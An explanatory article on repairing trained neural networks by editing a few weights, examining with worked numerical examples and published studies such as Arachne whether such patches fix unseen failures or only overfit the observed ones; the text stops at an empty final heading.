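# Whether repairing a few localized weights of a neural network generalizes or overfits the observed failures

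## What is a localized weight repair, and what would count as generalizing?

Neural network repair means correcting a trained network's mistakes by editing the network instead of retraining it from scratch. A localized weight repair changes only a few of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, chosen because they look responsible for a mistake. A network may have tens of thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. Retraining takes data and computing time, and Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) point out in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that it guarantees neither that the mistake will go away nor that everything the network got right will stay right. A small edit may fix the weakness behind the mistake, or it may correct only the cases that somebody happened to observe.

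A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which does a little arithmetic. A neuron multiplies every number that arrives from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, and it feeds the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, over many examples with known answers, so as to shrink a measure of error called the loss. In a classifier the last layer has one neuron per class, which computes that class's score:

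$$s_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to class $j$, and $b_j$ is the constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. If a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat" and 4.3 for "dog", the network predicts "dog", and a modest change to one or two of the weights used in those scores could change the prediction to "cat".

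That photograph is a failing input, also called a counterexample, which is an input on which the network gives a wrong output or violates a stated requirement. A failure type is the set of all failures with the same true class and the same wrong prediction, so cats classified as dogs are one type and dogs classified as cats are another. In Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023), *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified cats as dogs 175 times and dogs as cats 156 times on 10,000 test images.

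### Choosing the weights, then changing them

A localized repair starts with localization, which means ranking weights or neurons by how strongly they are suspected of producing a failure and choosing the top few. This is done partly because searching over every weight at once would take a great deal of computation, as *NeuRecover* (2022) explains of one common search method. One basis for the ranking is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss on the failing input would change if a given weight moved a little. Another is the weight's contribution to the output, $w_{ij}a_i$ in the formula above. Arachne, the repair tool of Sohn and colleagues, uses both.

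The next step is to find new values for the chosen weights, and the resulting change is called the patch. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing repair methods into three families. Search methods try many candidate values and keep those that score well. Constraint-solving methods write the desired outputs as mathematical constraints and solve for weights that satisfy them. The third family leaves the weights unchanged and alters the flow of information through the network, for instance by freezing the output of a neuron suspected of causing the failure. Search methods usually score a candidate on some inputs the network already handles correctly as well as on the failing ones, because otherwise a patch that labeled every picture "cat" would score well on misclassified cats.

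Sun and colleagues set two conditions for a successful repair. If $V$ measures how badly a network violates the desired property, the repaired network $f'$ must satisfy $V(f') \le \tau$ for a chosen threshold $\tau$, and its accuracy on clean data may fall by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. This definition is sensible, but it leaves open most of the difficulty, which is whether $V$ is measured on the same inputs that guided the repair.

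### Overfitting in program repair

Software engineers had already encountered this problem in automatic program repair, where a tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and edits the code until every test passes. For years, many evaluations counted the bug as fixed once the tests passed. But a few tests cover only a few inputs, and many incorrect programs give the right results on those inputs.

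Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured how much this matters. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's specification, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, only the instructor's tests. They ran each tool 62,240 times, varying the random seed and the share of those tests it received, and then ran the other set on every patch that passed all the tests the tool had received.

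The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. By construction, every patch passed all the tests used to build it.

One of the median programs shows how a patch can pass every test used to create it and still introduce errors. In this case, the researchers had swapped the roles of the test suites, so GenProg used the generated tests. The student's code failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch in effect returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, unless an earlier check had already caught the case. The patch passed all six tests because only one had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median. But given 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8, while the student's original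 correctly returned 6. On the instructor's seven tests, the patch fixed one failure and introduced two.

Some of the other program-repair results are also worrying for networks. TrpAutoRepair's patches were more likely to break working behaviour when the program already passed most of its tests, and a trained network with 90% accuracy is in a similar position. Smith and colleagues also found no significant difference between GenProg's original patches and versions stripped down to their essential edits, although one might expect a minimal edit to have less room for special-casing the tests. A line of C is very different from a weight, so these results prove nothing directly about networks. They do suggest that the small number of weights changed shouldn't count as an argument that a patch generalizes unless there is evidence that small patches generalize better.

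The students overfitted too, by an amount not statistically distinguishable from the tools'. The programs were small (the reference solutions ran from 13 to 24 lines), so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones.

Repair methods that are more principled than the guessing of GenProg and TrpAutoRepair can also overfit, because exact reasoning about the given tests does not supply information that the tests lack. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested such methods, mainly Angelix, which works out from the tests which values a suspicious expression would have to take and then constructs an expression that takes them. On a subset of the same student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches (75%) failed at least one held-out test; on a set of programming-contest bugs, 44 of 81 (54%) did. These percentages count patches with any held-out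 failure, so they are not comparable with the 75% of tests passed in the earlier study.

### What to test a patched network on

Following this literature, an overfitting patch is one that satisfies the inputs used to build it but fails on independent inputs that test the same behaviour or existing behaviour. For networks the definition needs some loosening, because a network patch rarely corrects every failure it was given, and nobody expects a classifier to be right every time. Overfitting becomes a matter of degree, and the answer depends on which inputs one tries. There are four sets worth keeping apart:

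- The failing inputs given to the repair. These are "seen" failures, because they guided the choice or the new values of the weights. The repair rate is the share of failing inputs that the patch corrects, and a high repair rate on this set shows that the search succeeded at what it was searching for.
- Unseen failures of the same type. If a classifier mistakes 175 cats for dogs, the repairer can use 100 and hold back 75. A repair rate that drops sharply from the seen cats to the unseen ones is the most direct sign of overfitting.
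- Inputs close to a repaired one, such as the same photograph with slightly different lighting. A patch could correct a photograph and still miss its near-duplicates.
- Inputs that were already correct. These reveal the damage.

A provable repair guarantees correct outputs on a given finite set or region of inputs, which can include inputs close to a repaired one. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method with a guarantee for regions. The user specifies the corners of a bounded, flat-sided region, and the repaired network meets the requirement at all of the infinitely many points inside. The guarantee does not cover points outside the region.

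Researchers use several easily confused measures of the damage a repair does. The break rate is the share of previously correct inputs that the patch makes wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of those newly wrong inputs as a share of the whole test set. Drawdown, a term from work on provable repair, is the loss of accuracy on inputs outside the repair's target. It is a net figure, so inputs outside the target that the repair happens to fix offset those it breaks.

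### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs right and 1,000 wrong. To keep the arithmetic short, all 1,000 failures are of one type, though a real ten-class problem has 90 possible types. The repairer uses 50 of the failures to build a patch. The patch corrects 40 of those 50 and 300 of the other 950, and it breaks 360 inputs that the classifier used to get right. Ishimoto and colleagues sort outcomes into a two-by-two table, which is shown below for this example.

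| | Wrong after the patch | Right after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 660 | 340 |
| Right before | 360 | 8,640 |

For drawdown, the target is the 50 failures given to the repair, which leaves 9,950 inputs outside it. The network got 9,000 of those correct before the patch and 8,940 after it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seen repair rate | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Unseen repair rate | 300 / 950 | 31.6% |
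| Break rate | 360 / 9,000 | 4% |
| Negative flip rate | 360 / 10,000 | 3.6% |
| Drawdown | (9,000 − 8,940) / 9,950 | 0.6 percentage points |
| Net change in correct inputs | 340 − 360 | −20 |

Reporting only the 80% would make the repair look successful. The 31.6% is lower but still represents real generalization, because the patch corrected 300 inputs that played no part in building it. However, the patch also broke 4% of the inputs the network had handled correctly. Correct inputs outnumber failing ones nine to one, so the patch broke more inputs than it fixed, even though it fixed 34% of the failing inputs overall. Accuracy fell slightly, from 90% to 89.8%.

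The net change can also mislead. A patch that corrected the same 40 seen failures and no unseen ones, while breaking 60 correct inputs, would also score −20. That patch would have done little more than memorize its examples, while the patch in the table learned something about the failure type but broke many more correct inputs. Neither overall accuracy nor drawdown alone can distinguish these cases of overfitting and generalizing, since a drawdown of 0.6 points is compatible with 60 broken inputs or, as here, with 360.

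Real repairs show the same ambiguity. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes a language model that edited the weights of networks with planted flaws. Its edits removed all 16 flaws it had detected, and 14 of the 16 repairs broke no correct decision. A scripted repair, which was told the broken rule, also fixed every network it was applied to, so the two methods tie on repair rate. However, the scripted repair made correct decisions wrong in 6 of 18 networks, with as many as 5,074 requests affected. Failed repairs also differ in whether they do harm. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) describes a model's attempts to fix game-playing networks, and reports whether each attempt did harm alongside the repair rate, because some of the unsuccessful patches left the network worse than before.

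The question underlying all these measures is what the patch corrects. Sohn and colleagues speak of "faults" in networks only for convenience, noting that people put faults into code by mistake, whereas a network's errors emerge from training. Sun and colleagues base their method on the premise that a few critical neurons often cause the failures. The localized hypothesis is that a small set of weights produces the failure, so correcting them removes the failure and little else. The distributed hypothesis is that many weights that also serve correct behaviour produce the failure jointly, so changing a few tends to leave part of the failure in place and disturb things that worked.

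## Why does changing a few weights affect inputs nobody asked about?

A network uses the same weights for every input. Editing a weight to correct the output for one photograph therefore changes the computation for every other photograph in which the activation that the weight multiplies is not zero. This is how a patch can fix failures that weren't used to build it, and also how it can cause new ones. For weights in the last layer, the effect is simple enough to calculate exactly. The derivation and numerical example below don't come from a published source, but they need only the formula for a class's score.

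### The effect of a last-layer patch

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat, $x_0$, as a dog. Write $h(x)$ for the list of activations that an input $x$ produces in the next-to-last layer, and $h_0$ for the list that $x_0$ produces. On $x_0$ the "dog" score leads the "cat" score by $m_0$. The repairer adds a list of changes $D$ to the weights of the "cat" score. That score is a weighted sum of activations, so on any input it changes by

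$$D \cdot h(x) = \sum_i D_i\,h_i(x)$$

To correct $x_0$, the change $D \cdot h_0$ has to exceed $m_0$. Many choices of $D$ achieve this. The one with the smallest sum of squared changes is proportional to $h_0$ itself:

$$D = \frac{m_0}{\|h_0\|^2}\,h_0$$

Here $\|h_0\|^2$ is the sum of the squared activations. Strictly, this $D$ only produces a tie, and the repairer must make it slightly larger. It changes the whole row of weights behind the "cat" score, and it raises that score on any other input $x$ by

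$$m_0\,\frac{h_0 \cdot h(x)}{\|h_0\|^2}$$

If the repairer is allowed to change only weight $j$, the change must be $m_0/h_{0j}$, where $h_{0j}$ is the activation that this weight multiplies on $x_0$. The "cat" score on $x$ then rises by $m_0\,h_j(x)/h_{0j}$.

Neither expression depends on whether $x$ shows a cat or a dog. The rise helps close the gap on an unseen cat that the network mistakes for a dog, but it also reduces the correct answer's lead on a correctly classified dog. The same term can therefore repair unseen failures and damage correct inputs. A patch can repair the failures without the damage only if the activations (or the leads) of the two groups differ in the right way.

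Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Their activations are never negative, so neither of these two patches can lower the "cat" score on any input. This fits what Sohn and colleagues observed when patches for cats mistaken for dogs made their classifier misclassify some dogs it had previously classified correctly.

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect in a toy network. Raising one last-layer weight from 1.5 to 1.6 lifts the correct class's score on a failing input from 5.62 to 5.95, just past the rival class's 5.91. The neuron that feeds this weight is also active on four of the other five inputs, so the same class's score rises on those four too. One of them already belongs to that class, so the rise strengthens its label. The other three belong to the rival class and keep their labels only because the rise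 is too small to change them.

The side effect disappears when $h_0 \cdot h(x)$ is zero. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes the same condition by treating a layer's weights as a memory that returns a value for each key, where a key is a list of activations. It notes that unique retrieval is possible if the keys are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. With ReLU activations, two inputs meet this condition only if no neuron is active on both, which is unlikely for a cat and a dog similar enough for the network to confuse.

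Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Researchers edit these models' weights to change a stored fact, such as which team an athlete plays for. Facts that depend on the team should then change, but the athlete's nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the wanted and unwanted changes as two responses to one update. Averaged over five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Corruption was more common where the preserved facts' activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the edited fact's, as expected from the dot product. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't manipulate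 that similarity.

However, the two rates don't have to rise together. GLAME, the editing method that updated the most related facts (68.2%), also corrupted the fewest facts meant to be preserved (54.5%). A shared term makes the two effects hard to separate, but it doesn't determine how much of one comes with the other.

### A worked example with three activations

Take a network with three activations in its next-to-last layer, and suppose that the lead of "dog" over "cat" on any input is

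$$\frac{7h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3}{30}$$

The failing cat has activations $(2, 1, 1)$, so "dog" leads by $18/30 = 0.6$. The squared activations add up to 6, which makes the whole-row patch $(0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. Changing only the weight with the largest activation requires an increase of $0.6/2 = 0.3$, so the one-weight patch is $(0.3, 0, 0)$. Assume each patch is slightly larger, to break the tie. The table shows how much each patch raises the "cat" score on the failing cat and four other inputs.

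| Input | Activations | Lead of "dog" | Rise from whole-row patch | Rise from one-weight patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing cat, given to the repair | (2, 1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60, fixed | 0.60, fixed |
| Unseen failing cat | (1, 2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.60, fixed | 0.30, still wrong |
| Correct dog | (3, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.60, still right | 0.90, broken |
| Unseen failing cat | (3, 1, 0) | 0.77 | 0.70, still wrong | 0.90, fixed |
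| Correct dog | (0, 3, 3) | 0.40 | 0.60, broken | 0.00, still right |

Testing only on the cat $(1, 2, 2)$ and the dog $(3, 0, 0)$ would suggest that the whole-row patch generalizes safely and that the one-weight patch overfits and does damage. Testing the same patches only on the cat $(3, 1, 0)$ and the dog $(0, 3, 3)$ would suggest the opposite. The one-weight patch acts only through $h_1$, so it does well when $h_1$ is high on the failures and low on the correctly classified dogs, and badly when the reverse is true. The result depends on whether the chosen activation separates the failures from the correct inputs, and you can't tell that from the failing cat alone.

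The example also contains a limit that no choice of $D$ gets around. The failing cat's activations are a mixture of the two dogs' activations:

$$(2,1,1) = \tfrac{2}{3}(3,0,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0,3,3)$$

The last layer only adds up weighted activations and a constant, so for any weights, the lead of "dog" on this cat equals two thirds of the lead on $(3,0,0)$ plus one third of the lead on $(0,3,3)$. (Before the repair, that is two thirds of 0.7 plus one third of 0.4, which is 0.6.) Any edit to the last layer that makes the lead negative on the cat, whether it changes one weight or all of them, must therefore make it negative on at least one of the dogs. Correcting the cat without breaking a dog requires changing the activations, which means editing an earlier layer. Usman and colleagues warn that last-layer repairs may not generalize well and that the fault may lie at an intermediate layer,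 and mixtures like this one are a reason to take that warning seriously.

### Few weights, large changes

Which of the two patches in the example is smaller depends on how size is measured. The one-weight patch changes fewer weights, and its absolute changes add up to 0.3, against 0.4 for the whole-row patch. But its squared changes add up to 0.09, against 0.06. None of these measures determines which patch disturbs behaviour more, because that depends on the input. The one-weight patch moves the dog $(3, 0, 0)$ further than the whole-row patch does, but doesn't move the dog $(0, 3, 3)$ at all.

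Repair methods often minimize a measure like this anyway. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest weight change that corrects the given inputs, hoping to preserve the network's behaviour on all others. Their toy network scores a failing input at 11 for the wrong class and −11 for the right one. Changing one output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21, corrects the error. So does changing two weights in different layers by a total of 2.11, which they prefer because it "has a smaller impact on the DNN's behavior".

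Their numbers give little support for that preference. The first repair takes the scores to −11.1 and −11, and the second takes them to 1 and 1.1, so each repair moves the two scores by a total of 22.1 on the failing input. The second repair also changes an early weight by just 0.01, which is negligible as a change to the weights but eliminates an activation of 10 two layers later.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method that finds the smallest repair to a single layer, measured by either the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes. In one of their examples, the network takes a single number $x$ between −1 and 2, and the requirement covers only inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. The smallest repair changes one weight by 0.2, which moves the output by $0.2x$ for every positive $x$. The repaired network meets the requirement, but its output changes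 most outside the required range, by 0.4 at $x = 2$, compared with at most 0.3 within the range.

Making a last-layer patch smaller still helps, since halving it halves its effect on every input. The effect on an input can't exceed the size of $D$ (the square root of its summed squares) times the size of $h(x)$, so a small $D$ limits the damage. But that limit may be far larger than a particular dog's lead. Changing only a few weights doesn't by itself limit the damage, because one weight can change by any amount. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, likewise argue that weight changes may be a poor proxy for changes in the network's behavior.

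Large weight changes can also have small effects. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, most of the language model's repairs broke no correct decision, though some wrote weights as large as 20 million. These repairs turned existing neurons into new detectors, and even a huge weight has no effect on inputs where the detector's activation is zero. However, every edit that wrote weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used to save memory by storing numbers less precisely.

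### Why correcting the given failures proves little

A 100% repair rate on the seen failures may not be evidence that the patch has found their cause, because the repairer may have enough free weights to fit those failures regardless. Suppose it can change $k$ weights of the "cat" score and has at most $k$ failing inputs. Each input gives one equation, in which the weight changes times that input's activations must add up to the rise in score it needs. If the inputs' activations on those $k$ weights are linearly independent, meaning that no input's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others', the equations have a solution whatever the required rises are.

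The failing cats $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$ need their scores raised by 0.6 and 0.5. Changing the first two weights by about 0.233 and 0.133 produces those rises. But changing them by about 0.733 and −0.867 would raise the score of $(2, 1, 1)$ by the same 0.6 while lowering the score of $(1, 2, 2)$ by 1, pushing it further toward being classified as a dog. We can solve for the weight changes whether the correction is sensible or perverse, so finding a solution doesn't show that the correction reflects what cats have in common.

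If the repairer instead changes the second and third weights, the relevant activations of the cats $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. These are linearly dependent, so every patch moves the second cat exactly twice as far as the first. Any patch that corrects the first cat must therefore correct the second too. This dependence prevents the repairer from fitting arbitrary answers, and it also extends the repair to an input that nobody supplied.

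The same counting applies to whole models. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, note that a linear model with at least as many weights as data points can fit any labels, provided the data points are linearly independent. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing the true labels with random ones. One network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and otherwise the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on the test images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses these experiments to pose the puzzle of why a perfect fit so often generalizes. A repair's perfect score on the observed failures is therefore no evidence that it generalizes, and no proof that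 it overfits.

Choosing the smallest exact fit doesn't ensure that a repair will generalize. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear method to handwritten digits, and the smallest exact solution had a size of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the size rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. This shows that a solution's size is a poor predictor of test error when the activations differ, as they do between any two sets of weights that a repairer might choose. Because the comparison is between two ways of representing the images, it doesn't show that larger patches to one network would do better.

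Supplying more failures than there are free weights doesn't by itself prevent overfitting. A correction only has to exceed the wrong class's lead, not match it exactly, so raising one weight far enough will make the network label as "cat" every input on which that weight's activation is positive. The task is harder when the patch must also preserve correct inputs. Sohn and colleagues gave their tool five failing inputs at a time, and it selected about as many weights as failures, between 4.2 and 5.6 on average. But the search also scored each patch on 200 correct inputs, and on the CIFAR-10 classifier it corrected only 18% to 49% of the five failures on average. The chosen weights also may not all have fed one class. The counting argument describes how many failures a patch of this kind could fit, and a real search may fit fewer.

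In another respect, the number of changed weights understates how freely the repair can fit the failures. The tool used the failing inputs to choose a handful of the 40,960 weights in that classifier's last layer. Changing five weights chosen this way leaves more room for overfitting than changing five chosen in advance.

### Weights in earlier layers

Changing a last-layer weight changes one class's score in direct proportion. Changing an earlier weight usually affects several scores, and in a ReLU network it can also switch neurons on or off. Another repair in the toy network of Usman and colleagues switches a neuron off. On one failing input, both classes score 12.68 and the network picks the wrong one. Changing a weight between the two hidden layers from −1.5 to −1.9 pushes a neuron's sum below zero, so the neuron switches off. Because that neuron feeds both scores, they change to 13.3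 and 10.5, and the network picks the right class. Making the weight still more negative has no further effect on that input, but it may switch the neuron off for other inputs.

Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example in which changing a weight switches a neuron on. The neuron outputs $\max(0, x - 1)$, so it is active only when $x$ is above 1. Changing its incoming weight from 1 to 2 makes the output $\max(0, 2x - 1)$, so the neuron is now active when $x$ is above 0.5. At $x = 0.75$, this moves the network's output from −0.75 to −0.25. A slight change to the weight would have had no effect there, so a repairer who judged side effects by the gradient would have predicted none. The weight controls both how strongly the neuron responds and which inputs it responds to, which they call coupling. In a deeper network, the altered output can also switch neurons in later layers on or off.

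Their method avoids the problem by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which neurons are on for each input, and the repair changes only the other copy, which computes the values. Because the repair can't switch neurons on or off, changing one layer's weights by $\Delta$ changes the output on any input $x$ by exactly $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. This has the same form as $D \cdot h(x)$, so the conclusions about shared effects and counting apply to any layer, with rates of change in place of activations. In an ordinary ReLU network, the formula holds only if the change is too small to switch any neuron.

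Side effects can also be limited because each ReLU neuron is active on some inputs and not others. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) studies how a small training step on one input changes the prediction on another. To a close approximation, the change is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs' gradients. For a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, the paper shows that the change also depends on how many neurons are active on both inputs, and dissimilar inputs tend to share fewer. In two experiments on artificial shapes, updates to ReLU networks tended to affect distant inputs less. The correlation between the distance separating two inputs and the relative size of the change was −0.97 and −0.92 for these networks, against −0.48 and −0.14 for networks of the same size without the ReLU.

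This is a reason to hope that patches will fix similar failures and leave other inputs unchanged, but He and Su's updates changed all the weights together. When a repair changes only a few weights, the dot product includes only the entries for those weights, and with one weight it is a single product. A patch may then affect two photographs differently even if they are similar in every other respect. Similarity also doesn't follow the class labels, since a cat that the network mistakes for a dog may well have more in common with the dogs than with other cats.

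## Do patches fix unseen failures of the same kind?

Patches often fix unseen failures, at least in image classifiers and when the failures all belong to one type. The most detailed early test is in *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2023), a later version of the 2019 paper that introduced the Arachne tool. The 2023 version searches for patches and scores them differently, so numbers from the two versions shouldn't be mixed. The networks were small, and the results show what localized repair could do for classifiers of that period.

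### How Arachne builds a patch

Once localization has chosen the weights, usually around ten, Arachne looks for new values by differential evolution, a search method that gradually improves a population of candidate patches. Each candidate lists one value for each chosen weight. The search starts with 100 candidates, whose values come from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the weights in that layer. To make a new value for a weight, it takes three candidates at random and adds part of the difference between two of them to the other:

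$$v = x_1 + F\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

Here $F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the three candidates hold 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 for some weight and $F$ is 0.5, the new value is 0.4. The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores at least as well. The search runs for at most 100 rounds and stops early if the best candidate stays the same for ten.

The score, or fitness, adds up points over the inputs that were correct before the repair and the failing inputs given to it:

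$$\text{fitness} = \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{correct}} s(x) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{failing}} s(x)$$

An input scores $s(x) = 1$ if the patched network classifies it correctly and $s(x) = 1/(1+\text{loss})$ if not. The score for a wrong answer rises as the loss falls, so the search can detect when a patch is getting closer to correcting it. In the first version of the paper, a patch could also raise its fitness by making the network more confident about images it already classified correctly. Capping the score of a correct answer at 1 prevents this, and Sohn and colleagues describe the cap as a way to avoid that kind of overfitting.

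The factor $\alpha$ sets how much a failing input counts relative to a correct one. Suppose every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and so scores half a point. With $\alpha = 10$, the default, correcting one failure raises a patch's score by 5 points and breaking one correct input lowers it by 0.5, so a patch could break nine correct inputs for each failure it corrects and still increase its score. The researchers took the value 10 from program repair. They used 2 and 1 for two classifiers with only two and three classes, because they suspected that a larger $\alpha$ would overfit there. The formula does not penalize large weight changes.

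### Seen and unseen repair rates

The experiment used three classifiers: one for CIFAR-10, one for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes) and one for German traffic signs in 43 classes. Sohn and colleagues split each test set in half. One half supplied the failing and correct inputs for the repair, and they measured the unseen repair rate on the other. They repaired the 30 most frequent failure types one at a time, giving the tool every failure of that type in the repair half. These are the results for the most frequent type in each dataset, with the number of failures worked out from the published counts and rates:

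| Failure type | Failures in each half | Seen repair rate | Unseen repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats classified as dogs | about 104 | 83% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirts classified as T-shirts | about 65 | 75% | 59% |
| Traffic signs, most frequent type | about 17 | 53% | 47% |

The 12-point drop for cats is about twice the standard error for two groups of that size, so it probably reflects some overfitting. The drop for traffic signs is only one image, from nine corrected to eight.

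Other types varied a good deal. On CIFAR-10, the repair rate for cars classified as trucks fell from 78% on seen failures to 49% on unseen ones. For trucks classified as cars, it rose from 76% to 78%, and two more of the ten most frequent types also had slightly higher rates on unseen failures. The researchers summarized these results by dividing each type's unseen repair rate by its seen rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal.

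| Dataset | Mean ratio, top 10 types | Standard deviation | Mean ratio, top 30 types | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Traffic signs | 1.37 | 1.63 | 0.83 | 1.05 |

The averages exclude types for which the patch corrected none of the seen failures, because the ratio would divide by zero. This excluded no CIFAR-10 types, three of the 30 Fashion-MNIST types and five of the 30 traffic-sign types. The averages therefore measure how well a patch generalizes to unseen failures when it corrects at least some seen ones, not how likely it is to fix a given type.

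We can't learn much from the traffic-sign ratios because they are too unstable. Most of the top ten types had fewer than 17 failures in each half, and when the seen rate is low, a single image changes the ratio a lot. For one type, the repair corrected three seen failures and four unseen ones, which gives a ratio of 1.33. The published figures are also inconsistent. The text and the table list different wrong predictions for the most frequent type, and its reported ratio is 0.67, although 47% divided by 53% is 0.89.

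For one traffic-sign type, the researchers report repair rates of −8% and −15%. A share of corrected inputs can't be negative, so these figures look like the net fall in the number of errors of the targeted kind, which is negative when those errors increase. If so, a cat that was misclassified as a dog before the patch and as a frog after it would count as repaired, and the true repair rates may be somewhat lower than the reported ones.

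### Why a random mix is harder

Sohn and colleagues also gave Arachne a random tenth of each classifier's test failures, regardless of type, and repeated this 30 times. The repair rates were much lower. The researchers report repair rates for the given failures and for all failures, including the given tenth. Removing that tenth gives the unseen rate in the fourth column.

| Dataset | Given failures | All failures | Unseen failures (calculated) | Unseen divided by given |
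|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 0.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.43 |
| Traffic signs | 13.0% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 0.48 |

These ratios are lower than the averages for single types, so the mixed patches generalized less well. But most of the gap between 71% and 7% arose because the search couldn't correct the failures it was given.

There are good reasons to expect a patch to generalize better from one type of failure than from a random mix. Every cat classified as a dog needs a higher "cat" score relative to "dog", and because the network gives these images the same wrong label, their activations probably have a lot in common. A change that raises the score for one is therefore likely to raise it for the others, including those not used to make the patch. Failures in a random mix can require opposite changes. Judging by how common each type is, the 277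 CIFAR-10 failures in a typical sample included about 21 cats classified as dogs and 14 dogs classified as cats. Raising "cat" relative to "dog" helps correct the cats but makes the dogs worse, unless the chosen weights respond differently to the two groups. The other 240 or so failures involved other pairs of classes, and the patch had only about 12 weights with which to fix them all. A mix also contains only a few examples of most types, so the search has less information about each.

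The first version of the paper includes a smaller comparison on networks that the researchers deliberately undertrained. The repair rates given earlier for sets of five CIFAR-10 failures ranged from 18% to 49%. The 18% was for a random mix of failures, while sets of a single type reached at least 34%. Sohn and colleagues report that patches built from five cats classified as dogs reduced that error by 27.5% on the training images and by 21.3% on the test images. A patch built from a few failures can therefore generalize to some extent.

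### The comparison with Apricot

Apricot, an earlier repair tool by Zhang and Chan, changes weights throughout the network. It trains several copies of the network on parts of the training data and checks which ones classify a failing input correctly. It then moves the original network's weights toward those of the successful copies and away from those of the unsuccessful ones, and trains the network further.

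Sohn and colleagues ran Arachne and Apricot on five image classifiers, targeting the three most frequent failure types in each. On average, Arachne repaired 61.3% of the unseen failures of these types and Apricot repaired 10.2%. For the most frequent type, Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes and Apricot took 1.5 to 9.5 hours.

The gap in repair rates overstates Arachne's advantage, because the researchers altered Apricot for the comparison. They made it adjust weights only when it met a failure of the targeted type, cut its additional training from 20 passes through the data to five, and stopped it after 100 batches without improvement. They also ran it once per failure type, compared with 30 times for Arachne. Apricot's original purpose was to raise overall accuracy, which this test didn't measure. On two of the five classifiers it changed nothing, which pulled its average down. On Fashion-MNIST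 and traffic signs the two tools did about equally well on most types, though for shirts classified as T-shirts, Arachne cut the errors from 60 to about 20, while Apricot cut them only to 50.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods, including Apricot and Arachne, under one setup. Methods that retrain or adjust the whole model, such as Apricot, corrected more errors than those that edit selected neurons, such as Arachne. That ranking covers errors in general, so it doesn't contradict a result about single failure types. But it is a reason not to judge localized repair by the 61.3% against 10.2% result alone.

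The *Arachne* paper also compares its method with retraining only the weights that Arachne had selected. More surprisingly, this retraining almost never changed the number of targeted errors. The researchers suggest that gradient-based training gets stuck where differential evolution doesn't.

### What a high unseen repair rate can hide

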